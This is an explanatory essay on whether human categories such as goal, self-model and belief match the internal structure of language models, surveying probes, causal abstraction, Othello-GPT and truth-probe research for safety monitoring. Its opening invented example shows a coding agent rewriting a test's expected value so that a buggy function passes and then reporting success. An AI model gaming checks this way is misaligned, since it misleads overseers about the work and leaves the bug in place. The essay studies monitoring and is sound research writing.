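# Do human categories such as goals, self-model and counterfactual responses match the internal structure of AI models?

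## What a monitor reports and what a network contains

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, and what its internal states represent. One of its intended uses is safety monitoring. A monitor would read a model's internal state while the model works and alert people when something looks wrong, ideally before any harm appears in the output. Because the monitor has to report in terms that people understand, people choose the terms, or monitoring categories. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists deception, harmful intent, power seeking, situational awareness and manipulation among those now in use. Whether anything inside the network matches these categories is an open question, even when the categories are well chosen.

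An invented case makes the question concrete. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, gets the instruction to make a failing test pass. The project contains a function that counts the days between two dates. The test runs the function on 1 March and 1 April and expects 31, but the function has a bug and returns 30. The agent opens the test file, changes 31 to 30, runs the test, which now passes, and announces that the job is done. A monitor attached to the agent then files a report with three fields:

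- Goal: get the test to pass.
- Self-model: an assistant with permission to change any file in the project.
- Counterfactual response: would have repaired the function if the test file had been read-only.

This looks like a sensible incident report, but each line assumes that the network contains something the monitor can read. For the goal field to be accurate, the network must contain a state that represents an outcome and steers the choice of edits towards it. Finding that the concept of a passing test is active would not be enough. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the same content can be a goal, a belief or a supposition, and that these lead to very different behaviour. The agent might be trying to make the test pass, believe that it already passes, or suppose that it passes to see what would follow. For the self-model field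 to be accurate, the network must represent this particular agent rather than coding assistants in general.

The counterfactual field differs from the others because it describes something that did not happen. The test file was not read-only, and the run need not contain any trace of what would have happened if it had been. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would carry in its current activity, from dispositions, which are mostly inactive and which it would carry in its weights (the fixed numbers that training produces). If that is right, a monitor that reads only current activity may have no evidence for this field, and its entry would be a guess.

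Training does not require a network to keep its goal, self-model and dispositions separate. Developers train a language model to predict text and then, for a coding agent, typically reward it for completed tasks. Both procedures score outputs, so a network that keeps the three distinct gets the same score as one with a single blended pattern, something like "the check is easier to change than the thing it checks", if the two produce the same outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu made a more general version of this point in 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not follow the steps people take when they weigh arguments or run experiments, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reach the same knowledge as people for the same effort. Training text does create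 some pressure toward human categories, because people write constantly about what they want and who they are, and tracking those things helps to predict what they write next. But a network can track the goals of people in a text without having a goal of its own that can be read from a particular place inside it.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another step transforms each vector separately. The layer adds the results to the vectors it received and passes the sums to the next layer. After the top layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks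 one token, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

The numbers computed along the way are the activations, and together they make up the model's internal state at that moment. For example, a model with 40 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers has 200,000 activations per token, even counting only one vector per layer. Once the agent has read 10,000 tokens of code and instructions, that makes two billion. These activations don't form a single space in which a person could look up the goal, because different layers, token positions and components each produce their own vectors, as Pierucci and colleagues note.

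Some of a network's internal activity consists of representations, which are patterns that reliably track something and that the network's later computation uses. Chalmers warns that AI researchers often apply the word to any internal activity, whereas a true representation stands for something, as the symbol "2" stands for a number.

The pattern can be spread over thousands of activations. Often it seems to be a direction, a fixed proportion in which many numbers rise and fall together. The standard example comes from early word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Other patterns have different shapes. Engels and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that models arrange weekdays and months in circles and use the circles for calendar arithmetic. No accepted theory covers all of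 these cases, which is a problem for anyone building a monitor because the tools below mostly look for directions.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a human label from a network's activations. For the coding agent, one might record the activations at one layer just before each of several thousand edits, and have people label each edit "alters a test" or "alters the code". The simplest probe is a weighted sum. Suppose the vector had only four numbers, $h = (0.8, -0.3, 1.2, 0.1)$, and that training gave the probe the weights $(1.5, 0.5, 1.0, -2.0)$ and a constant of $-1.0$. Then

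$$z = 1.5(0.8) + 0.5(-0.3) + 1.0(1.2) - 2.0(0.1) - 1.0 = 1.05$$

and the usual conversion to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, gives 0.74. The probe puts the chance that the agent is about to alter a test at 74%. At another moment the vector might be $(0.2, 0.4, -0.5, 0.3)$, for which $z = -1.6$ and the probability is 17%.

The probe's output gets its meaning entirely from the labels. If the label is "has the goal of passing the test", the probe will return a number for that on every input, whether or not the network contains such a goal. The probe may also detect something that was only correlated with the label. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells a parable about a classifier meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one. The classifier did very well on photographs held back from the same batch and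 badly on new ones, because it had learned to measure brightness. Similarly, if most of the labelled test edits happened late in long sessions, a probe for test editing could measure session length instead.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector as a very long list of features (100,000, say), of which only a few dozen are active, and then rebuilds the original vector from the list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and active features. The list is longer than the vector because a network can pack more features than it has dimensions into overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models, as Pierucci and colleagues recount. People apply human categories after training, when they name the features. For example, someone might notice that the passages on which feature 41,207 is active all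 come from test files and name it the test-file feature. If nobody can see what the passages have in common, the feature stays unnamed.

Probes and sparse autoencoders leave the network unchanged. An intervention changes activations by adding, removing or swapping a pattern, so researchers can see what changes downstream. If $r$ is a direction of length one, adding it means replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha r$ for some strength $\alpha$, and removing it means replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot r)\,r$. The best-known case that Pierucci and colleagues cite is a direction for refusal, which Arditi and colleagues identified. When they removed it, the model refused requests far less often, and when they added it, the model refused more, an effect that an accurate probe alone could not have shown.

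### Present, used, and divided as people divide it

Even if a probe can find something in a model, it takes at least two more steps to show that the model has it as a category.

A probe would almost certainly detect the information that the open file is a test, because the file's name is in the text the agent has read. We would learn almost nothing from this about why the agent changed 31 to 30. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers would remove the direction that the probe found and run the agent again. If the agent makes the same edit, the edit did not depend on that direction, though it may have depended on another copy of the information elsewhere in the model.

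If removing the direction does stop the edit, the information is present and the model uses it, but the monitor's heading could still be wrong. The same removal might also stop the agent from updating an expected value after a deliberate change to the function, or from lengthening a time limit that was always too short. A programmer would call the edit from 31 to 30 cheating and the others maintenance, but the network might have a single pattern for all of them, roughly "change what the check compares against". The heading would then describe only the part of that pattern that people call cheating, and the monitor would raise alarms during honest work. The probe's accuracy would not reveal this problem if the labelled examples happened to include no maintenance.

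A trained network's native structure is the set of distinctions it represents and uses, whether or not people have words for them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a researcher can locate a piece of this structure, measure when it is active and show how it affects behaviour, yet still be unable to say what distinction it represents. They also explain that the record so far may look better than it should because most studies look for a property that people have already specified. The successes show a substantial overlap between human categories and native structure, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, but they provide little evidence about how much native structure lies outside that overlap.

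### Where the worry came from

The worry is older than large language models, and it began as a problem for the agent itself. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considered an agent that has a goal and then changes its ontology, the set of distinctions it uses to divide up the world. An agent that models the world with classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms at all. The goal would then no longer refer to anything, and the agent could not plan until someone or something repaired the goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

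De Blanc's repair was to translate the new ontology, $O_1$, into the old one, $O_0$. He looked for a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If $U$ is the old utility function, which assigns a score to each old state, then $U \circ \phi$ scores the new ones. He chose $\phi$ and a second map from $O_0$ to $O_1$ together, so that each model's transitions between states and sensor readings, once translated, would match the other's as closely as possible.

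In his tiny test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two inner places of the old corridor. In the new corridor, the right end got a utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as one would hope.

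De Blanc observed that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information, but his matrices return the middle place as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and nearly all the rest goes to its two neighbours. That is harmless for an agent whose goal is the right end. But a monitor whose categories were the four old places could never report "in the middle", however good its translation. This was also an easy case, with both ontologies written out by hand. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it would not scale to large ontologies.

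Soares discussed this problem under the name "ontology identification" and credited it to de Blanc. In his example, programmers want a system to produce diamond, and they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a nuclear model of physics, whose basic items are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms anywhere. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an undated page on a wiki about AI alignment, separates two difficulties in this example: we might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or we might know but be unable to find them in the agent's model. A monitor mostly faces the second difficulty. In the case of the test file, people agree about what happened but don't know where in two billion numbers to look for the reason. The page also predicts that trouble will start long before an AI discovers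 new physics, because the AI is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds first.

By 2021 attention had moved from an agent's goals to its knowledge. When ARC announced its report on how to get a model to disclose its knowledge, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and his co-authors used "ontology identification" only for the special case in which the learned model works by probabilistic inference and corresponds in some way to the human model, and people have to find the correspondence.

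An "ontology mismatch" occurs when people and an AI divide the world into different categories. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects and an AI in terms of atoms, though the authors considered this example more useful as an illustration than likely to happen. An AI might also forecast the course of a society from principles that never mention any individual's beliefs. The authors worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's distinctions are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours, and perhaps not anything we would recognise as abstractions. They gave the example of language models, where people could recognise some of the internal computation but a good deal of it was unrecognisable. They were unsure how much this matters, and estimated that ontology identification made up anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

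All these examples concern categories for the outside world: corridors, diamonds, atoms and societies. The monitor's three fields concern the network itself, which may make the problem harder. De Blanc had reason to expect his two ontologies to resemble each other because both were models of the same reality. People developed the categories of goal and self-model to understand people. A network is a different kind of object, so any resemblance between its internal structure and these categories would need another explanation.

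We can also doubt that a network has an ontology to identify. Talk of ontologies suggests a mind that first sorts its input into objects and categories and then reasons about them. In symbols, the network's function $F$ would split into a sorting step $O$ and a reasoning step $R$, so that $F(x) = R(O(x))$. But a layered network can be split this way after any layer. In a 40-layer network, $O$ could be the first 10 layers and $R$ the other 30, or $O$ could be the first 30 and $R$ the last 10. If we accept any split, the network has about as many ontologies as layers. If we require $R$ to look like reasoning with symbols, there may be no split that qualifies, because the network may keep filtering and recombining patterns through every layer. Probes and interventions would still work on such a network, but the answer to "what is the agent's goal?" could differ between layer 10 and layer 30,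 and nothing in the network would determine which answer is right.

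## What it takes for a human category to match an internal structure

A monitoring category can fit a network well at layer 10 and badly at layer 30, or work on short sessions and fail on long ones. A match is therefore a matter of degree, and four tests supply most of the grade:

1. A probe can decode the category from the activations, including on inputs unlike its training examples.
2. Changing the decoded pattern changes the model's behaviour in the way the category predicts.
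3. The same pattern keeps its meaning across subjects, phrasings and situations.
4. Rival categories fit worse.

A probe with 95% accuracy doesn't show that a category fits better than its rivals if probes for three other categories would have scored 95% on the same examples, but this comparison is easy to forget. How many of the tests matter depends on the purpose. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm could rely on decoding alone, provided the decoding worked on every input that mattered. People who want to know why the model acted, or what it would do next, need the other tests too.

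### The intervention test

The cleanest way to test whether a pattern does what its label implies is to replace it with its value from another input. Suppose we think a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and uses this to choose the verb. We run the model on "The key next to the counter" and on "The keys next to the counter". Then we run the singular sentence again, but at one layer we overwrite the supposed number pattern with its value from the plural sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now continue with "are", and if it still continues with "is", the hypothesis has failed on this pair.

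In symbols, let $b$ be the base input, $s$ the source input, and $r(s)$ the value of the pattern when the network $N$ processes $s$. Let $H$ be the human hypothesis, written as a small program in which the variable $Z$ stands for the category. The swap succeeds if

$$N\big(b;\; r \leftarrow r(s)\big) = H\big(b;\; Z \leftarrow Z(s)\big)$$

The left side is the altered network's output, and the right side is the output that the hypothesis predicts. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses interchange intervention accuracy as a score, which is the share of pairs for which this equation holds. The hypothesis describes the network exactly at 100% and only approximately below that. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the score as the measure of how good the approximation is.

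The right side of the equation is demanding because $H$ has to produce a definite output for every swap. This is easy for verbs. For a heading such as "goal" in a monitor's report, someone would first have to write down what the coding agent should do when it gets the goal from a different session and everything else stays the same, because the one-word heading doesn't specify this.

### Causal abstraction

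Most hypotheses have more than one variable. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a whole program, with all its variables, describes what a network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, introduce it with a task psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a circle and a smiling face with a frowning one. It is no for two diamonds and a smiling face with a frowning one. An obvious program for this task has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for "the first two objects are the same" and $B_2$ for "the last two objects are the same", and answers yes when $B_1 = B_2$.

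A network $L$ implements a program $H$, on this theory, if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. The map $\tau$ translates the network's state into the program's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the program. So intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the program.

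Geiger and colleagues include a toy network small enough to check by hand, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. One unit computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and the translation sets $B_1$ to "same" if the two units are equal. Two more units do this for the other pair. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the units for the first pair are both 0, so $B_1$ is "same", $B_2$ is "different" and the answer is no. On an input that begins with (1, 0), the units for the first pair are 1 and 0. If we copy these values into the earlier run, $B_1$ becomes "different". Both pairs are now "different", so the program's answer changes to yes, and the network's output changes to match.

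Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work on a network that had learned the same task, Geiger and other co-authors couldn't find any set of individual units that behaved like $B_1$. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, which means choosing new axes that each mix many units.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a program and a network can agree exactly under all corresponding interventions without this determining where in the network each variable is located. A stricter form of causal abstraction assigns every variable its own separate block. A monitor needs something like this stricter form because it has to read from a specific part of the network.

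### When the translation does the work

A rotation is a modest translation. If we allow any translation at all, the theory becomes empty. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, every network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for that task. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and the possible inputs must be countable. Every layer must also preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to any output if given the right activations.

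Roughly speaking, if a layer preserves everything about the input, the translation between its activations and the algorithm's variables can be a lookup table. For each activation vector, the table lists the value the algorithm's variable would have, and for each value after a swap, it lists an activation vector that leads to the desired output. The translation then contains the algorithm, so almost any network could be made to match it.

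The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem didn't cover. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesis had a single inner variable for the order in which the two names occur. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible non-linear map to look for this variable in Pythia models, which are small open language models. In untrained models with random weights, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers could also fit the algorithm to fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

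An obvious response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In the largest Pythia model they followed through training, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, which is how a test should behave. But some networks store information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues, whom Geiger and colleagues cite, trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks recorded a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. Researchers who allow only linear maps would miss a variable like this, but if they allow any map they will find variables that aren't there, which is the dilemma in the title of the 2025 paper. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form, so for now researchers may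 miss little by allowing only linear maps.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it is fatal. They argue that a translation that gives perfect control over the network would be enough if we cared about only one fixed set of inputs, but we almost always want to predict what a system will do on inputs that nobody has tried. For this, the variables have to be native to the way the system works, because a lookup table has no entries for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' own results fit this reply, since their learned maps did badly when the test sentences used names that hadn't occurred in training. Geiger and colleagues also report a finding by Huang and colleagues that variables located with linear maps help to predict how a model will do on odd variants of a task, such as a question about price ranges in Turkish lira.

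For safety monitoring, this reply seems right, because nobody has yet collected the inputs that matter most. It also makes the test across contexts much more important than it first appears, because without that test, a perfect score on swaps may mean only that someone trained a good translation.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Even a linear map can make a network appear to have a feature it doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rule that no competent model of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A linear swap can still make the model appear to follow this rule.

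A version with two numbers shows how. Let $g$ record the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and suppose that the network never uses $g$ to choose a verb. Let $n$ set the verb, −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both sentences have singular subjects, so $n = -1$ in each. Now describe the same state in new coordinates:

$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g$$

This is an ordinary invertible linear map, and we can recover the verb from $n = u + v$. The "man" sentence has $u = -1$ and $v = 0$. If we swap in $u = +1$ from the "woman" sentence and keep $v$ fixed, then $n = 1 + 0 = 1$, and the verb becomes plural. Keeping $v$ fixed made $n$ change with the gender, even though the swap appears to change only the gender.

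The paper calls this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper reports finding one for the invented grammar rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

In a more worrying example, the hypothesis sounds reasonable. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had suggested that language models might do the same. If Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a carry variable, then replacing its value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind worked well. But deleting the two dimensions that contained the supposed variable only reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12%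 on average. The model can therefore add almost as well without the supposed variable.

The researchers acknowledge that deletion isn't conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts, but the geometry supported the same conclusion. The direction that separated carrying from non-carrying problems was at a right angle to the direction that changed the answer. When the team ran the same analysis on real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. Researchers who swap a pattern to test whether it can control the behaviour should therefore also delete it, which gives some evidence about whether the model relies on the pattern when nobody interferes.

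### Four ways to fail

When a category doesn't match, it helps to know how it fails, because the remedies differ. There are at least four possibilities:

- Split: one category covers several internal variables. The coding agent might have one pattern for "the log reports a pass" and another for "this code is correct", while the monitor has a single field, "believes the test passes". When the two patterns disagree, the field has no right value.
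- Merged: several categories share one internal variable. The agent might have a single pattern for wanting the test to pass and for expecting it to pass. The monitor would then report a goal and a belief, and an intervention on either would change both.
- Shifted: the category and the variable mostly agree but draw the line in different places. A pattern labelled "true" might track what most people say is true. The two agree that Paris is in France, and they come apart over popular misconceptions.
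- Absent: nothing in the network corresponds to the category. The carry in Llama may be a case. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models use trigonometry to do addition, and a method like that could get by without a carry.

In all four cases, people start with a human category and look for its counterpart inside the model. Internal distinctions that have no human name are a separate problem.

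It can be hard to tell whether a network is using an unusual category or misapplying an ordinary one. Suppose a network for the pairs task treats one particular pair of different shapes as if they were the same. We could say that it represents sameness and gets one case wrong, or that it correctly represents an odd category, "the same, or that particular pair". The odd category fits the network's behaviour better, but Geiger and colleagues give reasons why we might prefer the ordinary one. It is simpler and may predict more, and the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Harding had earlier proposed three criteria for representation: the pattern carries information about a property, the system uses this information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. If we always redrew the category to fit the network's behaviour, the network could never misrepresent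 anything, and a monitor could never report that the network had something wrong.

### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known case in which a match appeared only after researchers changed the category involves the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs. A move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to produce legal moves from sequences of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board.

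Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the activations, using probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, recovered the board with high accuracy. When the team changed the internal board, the model's moves in certain situations changed to suit the altered position. These results suggested that the model had built a non-linear representation of the board.

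*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) described the same board using the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. With these labels the representation was linear, and adding and subtracting simple vectors was enough to control the model's behaviour accurately.

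A little algebra shows why the labels made such a difference. A disc's colour depends on its owner and on whose turn it is:

| The disc belongs to | Player to move | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| the player to move | black | black |
| the player to move | white | white |
| the opponent | black | white |
| the opponent | white | black |

Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then $c = m \times t$. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ plus a constant, and no such sum has the right sign for all four combinations of $m$ and $t$ (the best gets three). A non-linear probe can multiply them, so the successful one was probably converting "mine" and "theirs" to black and white itself, and its accuracy hid the fact that the network classified discs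 as "mine" or "theirs".

Of the four failures, "black" was a split category. The model had all the information, but in two variables that the human label combined. The model's division suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of mine and theirs, but needs two versions in terms of black and white. Someone who missed this and added the "mine" vector to a square to make it black would succeed on black's turns but make it white on white's turns.

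When a linear probe fails, the network may store the category non-linearly, or the category may be the wrong one. The probe's score alone isn't enough to tell which. Nanda and colleagues also found hints that several circuits might contribute to predicting legal moves late in the game. If so, even the right labels may not capture everything that determines the model's predictions at that stage.

The basic finding has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board layout without supervision, and the models had learned very similar features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. Othello is still a favourable case, because researchers know the true state of every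 square and already had the word "mine".

### Belief, the best-tested mental category

Nobody can look up what a model believes in the way that they can look up a square on a board. Belief has probably had more testing than any other mental category all the same. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when it would be useful to call an internal pattern a belief. Their candidate is a mark inside the model that sorts statements into true and false, or gives them some degree of confidence. It counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

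- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they are logically consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to compound sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model relies on the marks to decide what to output, in the role that a belief would have.

These closely resemble the tests at the start of this section. The main addition is coherence, included because beliefs are logically related to each other.

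The conditions came partly from failures. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes were very accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve if half the statements were true. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

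Burns and colleagues had relied mainly on coherence instead, which can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Their method also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. The underlying problem is that many things besides truth are coherent. The statements that hold in some imaginary world are consistent with each other, and what most Westerners believe is probably consistent enough to pass a coherence test. Accuracy has a similar problem, since the training data has to consist of settled facts, for which "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online".

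Later work explains part of the trouble with negation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a result by Bürger and colleagues, who found a two-dimensional "truth subspace" where others had looked for a single direction. One direction separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

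To see what this does to a probe, let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version, the general direction carries the value $\tau$ and the polarity-sensitive direction carries $\tau p$. On affirmative statements the two values are always equal, so training on those alone gives the probe no way to tell them apart. If it ends up weighting them equally, its score is

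$$\tau + \tau p = \tau(1 + p)$$

which is +2 or −2 for affirmative statements and 0 for every negated one. The probe then has nothing to go on when it meets a negation, and if the polarity-sensitive signal is the stronger of the two, it will get negated statements backwards. This can't be the whole story, given that some training on negated sentences didn't help.

The product $\tau p$ also represents whether a claim is true before any negation is applied. "Paris is not the capital of France" is false and negated, so $\tau p$ is +1, the same as for "Paris is the capital of France". The polarity-sensitive direction therefore behaves like a marker of whether the claim without the negation is true. Friedman and Duede think that a truth direction that is useful in only some cases would make a model's states quite different from human beliefs. That conclusion seems premature, because a person judging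 the negated sentence may well first think about whether Paris is the capital.

It is uncertain whether these results show uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for closely related sets of statements, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities, and Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. Friedman and Duede are more positive about later work. They read Marks and Tegmark (2024) and Bao and colleagues (2025) as suggesting that many of the worries about negation can be overcome, and that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth that carries over between datasets. The general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found also worked on new topics.

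It is harder to establish that a model uses the pattern as a belief. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement was true or false, altered the pattern thought to represent truth, and measured the change in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". This shows that the pattern can control a verdict, but a belief should affect much more than that. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a broader test, in which researchers would push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and then ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the pattern works as a belief about umbrellas.

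Even this test depends on what else is happening in the model. Accurate beliefs help a model that aims to mislead the user as well as one that aims to help, but the same change of belief would alter their advice differently. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about the model's goal to predict the effect, and that hypothesis is hard to test without assuming something about the model's beliefs. Parasite features add another doubt, because a truth direction might affect the output through an unrelated steering direction. Sutter and colleagues speculate that this could happen with probes in general. Friedman and Duede saw no consensus in 2026 on whether language models have beliefs, and they report that Goldstein and Levinstein judged the recent evidence on use to be unclear.

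### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that truth probes can't rule out acceptance as an alternative to belief. They take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, even without believing it. The coding agent might accept that a backup is complete, for example, because checking would take an hour. Accepted claims influence what a system does next, occur in many domains and have to be fairly consistent with each other, so a pattern for acceptance could meet much the same conditions as a pattern for belief.

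Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes. The truth probes described above learned from isolated factual statements with nothing at stake. Belief and acceptance coincide on such data, so the objection holds against the existing evidence.

The objection is weaker against probes in general, because researchers could vary evidence and stakes separately. Suppose they train a truth probe on ordinary facts and apply it to "the backup is complete" just before the agent runs a command. Across runs, they vary whether the backup log reports success or breaks off halfway, and whether the command deletes a temporary folder or a customer database. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 when the log reports success and the command deletes a temporary folder. If it still gives 0.9 when the command would delete the database, but the agent now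 stops to check, the pattern behaves like a belief. If it drops to 0.4 along with the agent's readiness to go ahead, acceptance is the better description. The researchers would also want readings for an irrelevant fact, such as "the project is written in Python", to check whether mentioning a customer database shifts every reading.

This design has a philosophical weakness. On some accounts, which Friedman and Duede also mention, beliefs are fragmented, meaning that the same person believes different things in different contexts. Someone who holds that the pattern is a belief could then explain the drop to 0.4 without conceding that it is acceptance. The experiment relies on the agent's behaviour as well as its activations, which supports part of Friedman and Duede's case for putting behaviour first. They regard designing a suitable dataset as a research task in itself.

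The distinction affects how someone reading the monitor's report should respond. If the agent wrongly believes that the backup is complete, showing it the broken log should be enough to stop it. If it has only accepted the claim, it may already represent the log as broken, and a rule requiring a check before any deletion would help more.

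## The case for categories that all capable minds share

Testing a category against one network takes a lot of work, and the result may not carry over to the next network. It would help to have a general reason to expect matches before anyone runs a test. The main argument of this kind has four premises:

1. The world has stable summaries that are far simpler than the world itself.
2. Learning to predict the world rewards a system for finding those summaries.
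3. Human concepts are summaries of this kind.
4. Mental categories such as "goal" are among those concepts.

If all four are true, a network that predicts well should end up with something like our concept of a goal, much as it ends up with something like our concept of a tree.

The best-known version is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he split it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away can be summarized in many fewer dimensions than the system has. The second, human-compatibility, is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use roughly the same summaries. These are the first three premises in a different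 order. In his slides on the hypothesis, Wentworth applies it to "most human concepts". Mental concepts could be among the exceptions, so the premise about goals needs its own defence.

### Summaries that the world supplies

Chaos soon erases nearly all information about the earlier positions and speeds of the molecules in a box of gas. The average energy survives, and *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses it as an example of a summary that connects the state of a gas at one time with its state at another. Similarly, we can predict a sled's speed from a few variables without tracking every snow crystal. Wentworth argues that summaries like these must be common, because science couldn't work the way it does without them.

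Wentworth and David Lorell have since given the idea a mathematical form. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* they imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about everything they can observe but use differently built models of the world. Alice might explain a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. They ask when something in Alice's model must have a counterpart in Bob's.

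Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) gives two conditions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what Alice and Bob observe, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model infers and doesn't observe directly. In their simplest, exact form, the conditions are:

- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
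- Redundancy: we can recover $\Lambda$ from any one part, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

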